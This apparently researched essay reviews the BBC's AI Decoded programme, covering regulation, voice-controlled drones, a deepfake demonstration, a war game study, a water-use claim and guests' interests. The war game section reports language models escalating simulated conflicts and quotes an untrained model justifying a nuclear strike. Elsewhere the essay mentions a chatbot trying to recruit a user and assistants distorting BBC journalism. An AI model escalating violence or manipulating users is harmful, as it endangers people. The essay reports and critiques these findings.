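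Lakhani and Leahy seem to have had different companies in mind. Small firms like those Lakhani defends mostly build products on models that others have trained, while the risk Leahy fears comes from the handful of companies training the most capable models. A law can bind those companies and largely spare the small firms. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recommends something close to this, a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

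The EU has reached a similar position, perhaps unintentionally. Its amendments postponed the duties on CV and exam software but left oversight of general-purpose models largely on schedule. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the most capable of those models.

This compromise gives Lakhani and Leahy much of what they wanted, but gives Hare less. A small company can do serious harm with a modest product. Character.ai was a few years old when one of its bots tried to recruit Hall, and a law that applied only to the developers of the largest models might have missed it. Rules for small firms can be simpler and cheaper to follow, but if Hare is right that someone must answer for present harms, a firm's size can't fully excuse it.

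### Voice-controlled drones

In November 2025 the programme reported on military drones that people control by voice. A language model turns a spoken order into commands the drones can carry out. An order to search the far side of a wood, for example, has to become a set of positions, heights and routes. Voice control is attractive because an operator can say what he wants done without steering each aircraft.

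Ordinary speech is vague, however, and the model has to fill in whatever the speaker leaves out. Two soldiers looking the same way can usually tell which building "that building" means, but software may have a different view and pick the wrong one. Misinterpreting a target could kill someone, whereas a chatbot user who gets a useless answer can try again.

The maker said that a human stays involved. This assurance is worth having, but it came from the company selling the system and could mean several things. A person might approve every strike after looking at the target, or might only give the first order and watch. Even required approval for each strike can become a formality if one operator is responsible for many drones and has a few seconds for each decision.

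A spoken order identifies a speaker, so responsibility is easier to trace than it was on Character.ai. It is harder to trace if the soldier gave a lawful order and the model misinterpreted it, since the maker may then share the blame. The EU AI Act will not settle who is responsible, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes, an exemption still in force in late 2026.

Leahy warned about concentrated power. Rulers who want to use force against their own people have always needed many others to carry out the orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Drones that follow spoken commands could reduce the number of people whose consent a ruler needs, perhaps to very few. Keeping a human involved doesn't protect against this if that human gives the unlawful order. Leahy shares Bengio's worry about machines that obey.

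## How well the programme informs its audience

On his website, Fraser says that AI Decoded aims to break down barriers for people who do not work with AI, and he promises "accurate and informative reporting". The programme does the first well. Its accuracy is harder to judge from so few transcripts, but two factual claims that viewers heard in February 2024 were partly wrong, one by a factor of about thirty.

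### Learning by demonstration

The programme is most informative when somebody tries a tool on air. When Priya Lakhani explained a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong that cost a company 25 million dollars, she cloned Christian Fraser's voice in about a minute. This showed viewers, without any technical explanation, that a phone call in their boss's voice is weak evidence that the boss is calling. But it explained only part of the fraud, because the employee in Hong Kong had joined a video call with several fake colleagues, which takes more work than copying one voice.

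Marc Cieslak made a short film with Veo 3, Google's video generator, and reported that about one shot in ten was usable. That figure is probably more useful to a beginner than the film itself. Companies advertise with the one good shot, and people who try the tool at home and get nine bad ones may well assume that they are doing it wrong. (The figure has no doubt dated, since video generators improve quickly.)

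In the education edition of June 2025, Stephanie Hare's virtual tour of an Arctic research station was also less polished than a sales pitch. Partway through the tour, she recommends giving the equipment "a good smack", according to the BBC News transcript.

### The war game study

In February 2024 Lakhani told viewers about a study in which language models escalated simulated conflicts. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight AI agents each run an imaginary country. All eight agents in a game used the same model, and the researchers tested five models. On each of 14 simulated days, every agent chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident. The researchers did not tell the models that it was a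 simulation. They scored each action by severity, from −2 for easing tensions to 60 for a nuclear attack.

Lakhani was right about the main result. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant move towards peace over the two weeks. They also tended to build up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed.

But she described one of the models, GPT-4-Base, as a budget version of GPT-4. It is actually GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. The difference is large, as the share of each model's actions that were nuclear shows:

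| Model | Trained to be less harmful | No incident | Invasion | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Llama-2-Chat | Yes | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4-Base | No | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% |

GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

Lakhani's mistaken reference to a budget version might lead viewers to conclude that the danger lies in buying cheap software, and that a government with enough money can avoid it. The study's results suggest instead that safety training accounts for much of these models' restraint. Rivera and colleagues add that such training seems easy to reverse, and that GPT-4-Base does not represent the models companies release.

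She may have confused it with GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time and had the highest average escalation score in all three scenarios, narrowly ahead of GPT-4-Base. The mistake could also be in the transcript, since the captions are not reliable word for word. The June 2025 transcript, for example, welcomes viewers to "ia decoded". But it is hard to think of a misheard word that would make a description of an untrained model sound like a description of a cheap one.

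The programme deserves some latitude here because it is live television. The paper also contains an error: it describes a rise in GPT-3.5's score from 10.15 to 26.02 as an increase of 256%, when the increase is 156%. The researchers call their work a proof of concept and warn that the wording of their instructions probably affected the results. The paper is good evidence that the models of 2023 could behave alarmingly in a war game, but much weaker evidence about what a defence ministry's system would do today.

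### Half a litre of water

Hare said in February 2024 that each interaction with ChatGPT uses half a litre of water. Her figure almost certainly comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, used half a litre for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers.

The researchers assumed that one answer takes 0.004 kilowatt-hours of electricity at the server. At Microsoft's average American data centre, cooling evaporates 0.55 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, or about 2 millilitres per answer. Power stations evaporate about 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour they generate, and the data centre draws 17% more electricity than its servers use, which adds nearly 15 millilitres. The total is about 17 millilitres, a little over a tablespoon, and Hare's figure is about thirty times as high.

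Her claim was about right if by an "interaction" she meant a conversation of thirty questions and answers, though few viewers would have understood it that way. Li and colleagues also call their estimate conservative, because a model of similar size has since used four times as much electricity per answer on newer equipment. But their highest figure for any location was 47.5 millilitres per answer, in Washington state, and four times that is 190 millilitres, which is still too little to support her claim.

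Later figures are lower. *Expert Assessment* (2025) reports Google's estimate that the median request to its Gemini chatbot uses 0.26 millilitres of water, and notes that this covers cooling at the data centre but not water used at power stations. The fair comparison is therefore with the 2 millilitres for cooling GPT-3, not the 17-millilitre total.

Specialists make similar mistakes. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) says that AI's water footprint could reach 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres by 2027. In the original research, that is the amount AI would withdraw from rivers and other sources, and most of it goes back. The researchers normally use "footprint" to mean the amount lost to evaporation, which is 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres.

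Hare's broader point that AI uses a lot of water still holds after the correction. AI's projected water withdrawal for 2027 is about half of the United Kingdom's annual withdrawal. But her version wrongly places the responsibility on users. A viewer who believes it might feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, when the location of the data centre matters far more. The same answer used nearly seven times as much water in Washington state as in Ireland.

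Both errors date from the period when a single expert usually discussed the week's stories with a non-specialist presenter. A panel is more likely to catch a wrong number, provided some of its members know the subject and have no commercial interest in it.

### Guests with something to sell

The education edition of June 2025 did not quite meet that condition, since Calum Worthy and Gary Shoefield came from 2wai, the company behind the Shakespeare avatar. An exchange with the avatar also promoted the programme itself. When Hare asked how much it would love watching AI Decoded, the avatar replied that its heart would "brim with excitement".

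The presenter began gently, with Worthy's acting career and the feedback from teachers. The evidence that pupils liked the avatar was Shoefield's own account of a classroom trial by BT, 2wai's partner. Mairéad Pratschke, the independent guest, said she had not had a chance to test it. She compared it to Character.ai, which she said students were also using for emotional support. Nobody asked Worthy or Shoefield whether 2wai's avatars might be used that way too.

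Hare asked about the cost of the product with less than a minute left in that part of the discussion. The presenter moved on to cheating before 2wai's guests could reply, then came back to Hare's question about three minutes later. Shoefield said the avatars were affordable but gave no price, and nobody asked for one. Nor did anyone ask how pupils might feel about a teacher reading what they had typed at home. Hare's sceptical question was a good one, but it did not make up for about twenty minutes of mostly favourable attention.

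To its credit, the programme returned to 2wai in November 2025, when it covered the company's avatars of dead relatives. In its listing, BBC News asks whether the innovation is "comforting - or dystopian?" and says, with suitable caution, that 2wai "claims" to help people remember their loved ones. It is unclear how hard the programme pressed the company, or whether it reminded viewers of the earlier appearance, because no transcript of that edition has been found.

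Other editions relied on people describing their own work. NHS doctors discussed a stethoscope they had developed, and an edition on robots took place in Google's robotics laboratory. The listing for an edition on ageing reads more like a press release than journalism, calling two researchers "brilliant" and suggesting that they might be closer than anyone else to the secret of a longer life.

The programme cannot entirely avoid guests with a stake in AI, because the people who build a system usually know most about how it works. Without them, it would have to rely on people who had only read about the technology. Lakhani could clone a voice on air because she works with this technology, but her business also gives her a stake in what viewers think of AI in education.

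Connor Leahy's interest is less obvious. As a company head who works on AI safety, he may attract money and attention when people fear losing control of AI. But he has also argued for limits on the most powerful systems, which would cost the industry a great deal, so profit seems an unlikely motive.

The November 2024 edition handled these interests well because Lakhani and Leahy disagreed, and each had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's case. Worthy and Shoefield were both defending the same product, the avatar. Inviting a teacher who had tried the avatar and disliked it would have improved their edition more than excluding the avatar's makers.

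### False storm videos and the BBC's own rules

After a hurricane struck Jamaica in late October 2025, false AI-made videos of the storm circulated online. The programme discussed them in the same edition as its report on voice-controlled drones. Advice about spotting fakes by eye soon goes out of date, because each new generator avoids some of the mistakes earlier ones made. Leahy argued on the programme that trust rests on institutions. If he is right, viewers should focus more on who is vouching for a video than on how it looks.

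Cieslak has explained to viewers that the BBC limits its own use of AI in news. According to *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*, an article in the trade magazine Broadcast, BBC staff must not use generative AI to write news stories or research facts, because it sometimes produces false or biased information. They may use it to translate stories, subtitle some radio programmes and help produce live text pages about football. Broadcast also reports on further guidance that tells producers to be open about such uses, including translation.

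These categories are not completely separate, because a bad translation can put a false statement into a news story just as bad research can. But the rule is easy to explain, and the programme's demonstrations seem compatible with it. The rule's stated purpose is to avoid misleading audiences, and a cloned voice does not mislead them if the presenter says it is a clone.

The BBC also has evidence for its caution. It told the EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, in an interview that it had let ChatGPT and other assistants use its website for a research project and found that they could distort its journalism. So a viewer who asks a chatbot what the BBC reported may get something the BBC never said.

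Leahy's answer works only for people who already trust the institution, as many do. The regulator Ofcom found in May 2025 that 70% of regular viewers of BBC television news rated it highly for accuracy and 68% for trust, but these are people who choose to watch it. Ofcom also wrote of a significant recent crisis over editorial decisions in BBC news. Among the wider public, 59% trusted the BBC in 2026, while only 30% trusted the news in general, according to *DNR 2026*, a summary of that year's Digital News Report. *Value of BBC News*, a government study, found that among people who distrust news in general, 44% were dissatisfied with the quality of BBC News and 20% were satisfied. A BBC warning about fake videos is least likely to persuade these people, who may need it as much as anyone.

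### How many people watch

Fraser's claim of "millions of viewers" on YouTube is impossible to check from the public record. Some transcripts of the videos include view counts, but these were recorded early and are a poor guide to the eventual total. The Internet Archive's copy of the June 2025 edition shows 500 views, presumably of that copy.

The claim is plausible if he means total views, which count one person who watches fifty editions fifty times. A weekly programme needs only about 40,000 views an edition to reach two million in a year. Brooker (2026) reported in *News booms on Youtube* that the BBC had 19.7 million YouTube subscribers by April 2026, more than any other English-language news publisher. 40,000 is about 0.2% of that number. It would be much more surprising if millions of people watched each week.

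The television audience is probably modest. *GB News beats Sky and BBC on average viewers for six months* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the BBC News channel averaged 74,500 viewers at any moment in December 2025. The figure for May 2026 was 81,500, according to GB News (2026). GB News is a rival channel with a motive for publishing the figure, but the numbers come from Barb, the industry's official ratings body. Many more people watch the channel at some point in a week, since most tune in briefly.

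Neither average is much use for judging AI Decoded. The December figure covers only 6 a.m. to 2 a.m., and the programme often airs outside those hours. For example, BBC News repeated an edition at 4.30 a.m. on Sunday 21 June 2026.

These hours do not fit the programme's aim well. The government research found that people without internet access or skills rely on television, radio and newspapers. These people are surely among the least familiar with AI, and they cannot easily catch up on YouTube or iPlayer. The Saturday afternoon broadcasts suit them much better than the overnight ones.

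The BBC and Ofcom appear to have published no audience figures for the programme, and no substantial press review of it has been found. *Announcing a new collaboration with the BBC* (2026), from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes the most closely related research under way, a project on how young people experience and trust AI. The project concerns AI in general, not this programme, and its early findings are due in the summer of 2026.

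Even good ratings would not show whether viewers understand AI better after watching. The BBC could find out fairly cheaply by asking a few hundred people, before and after they watch an edition, what they would do if a relative phoned and asked for money.
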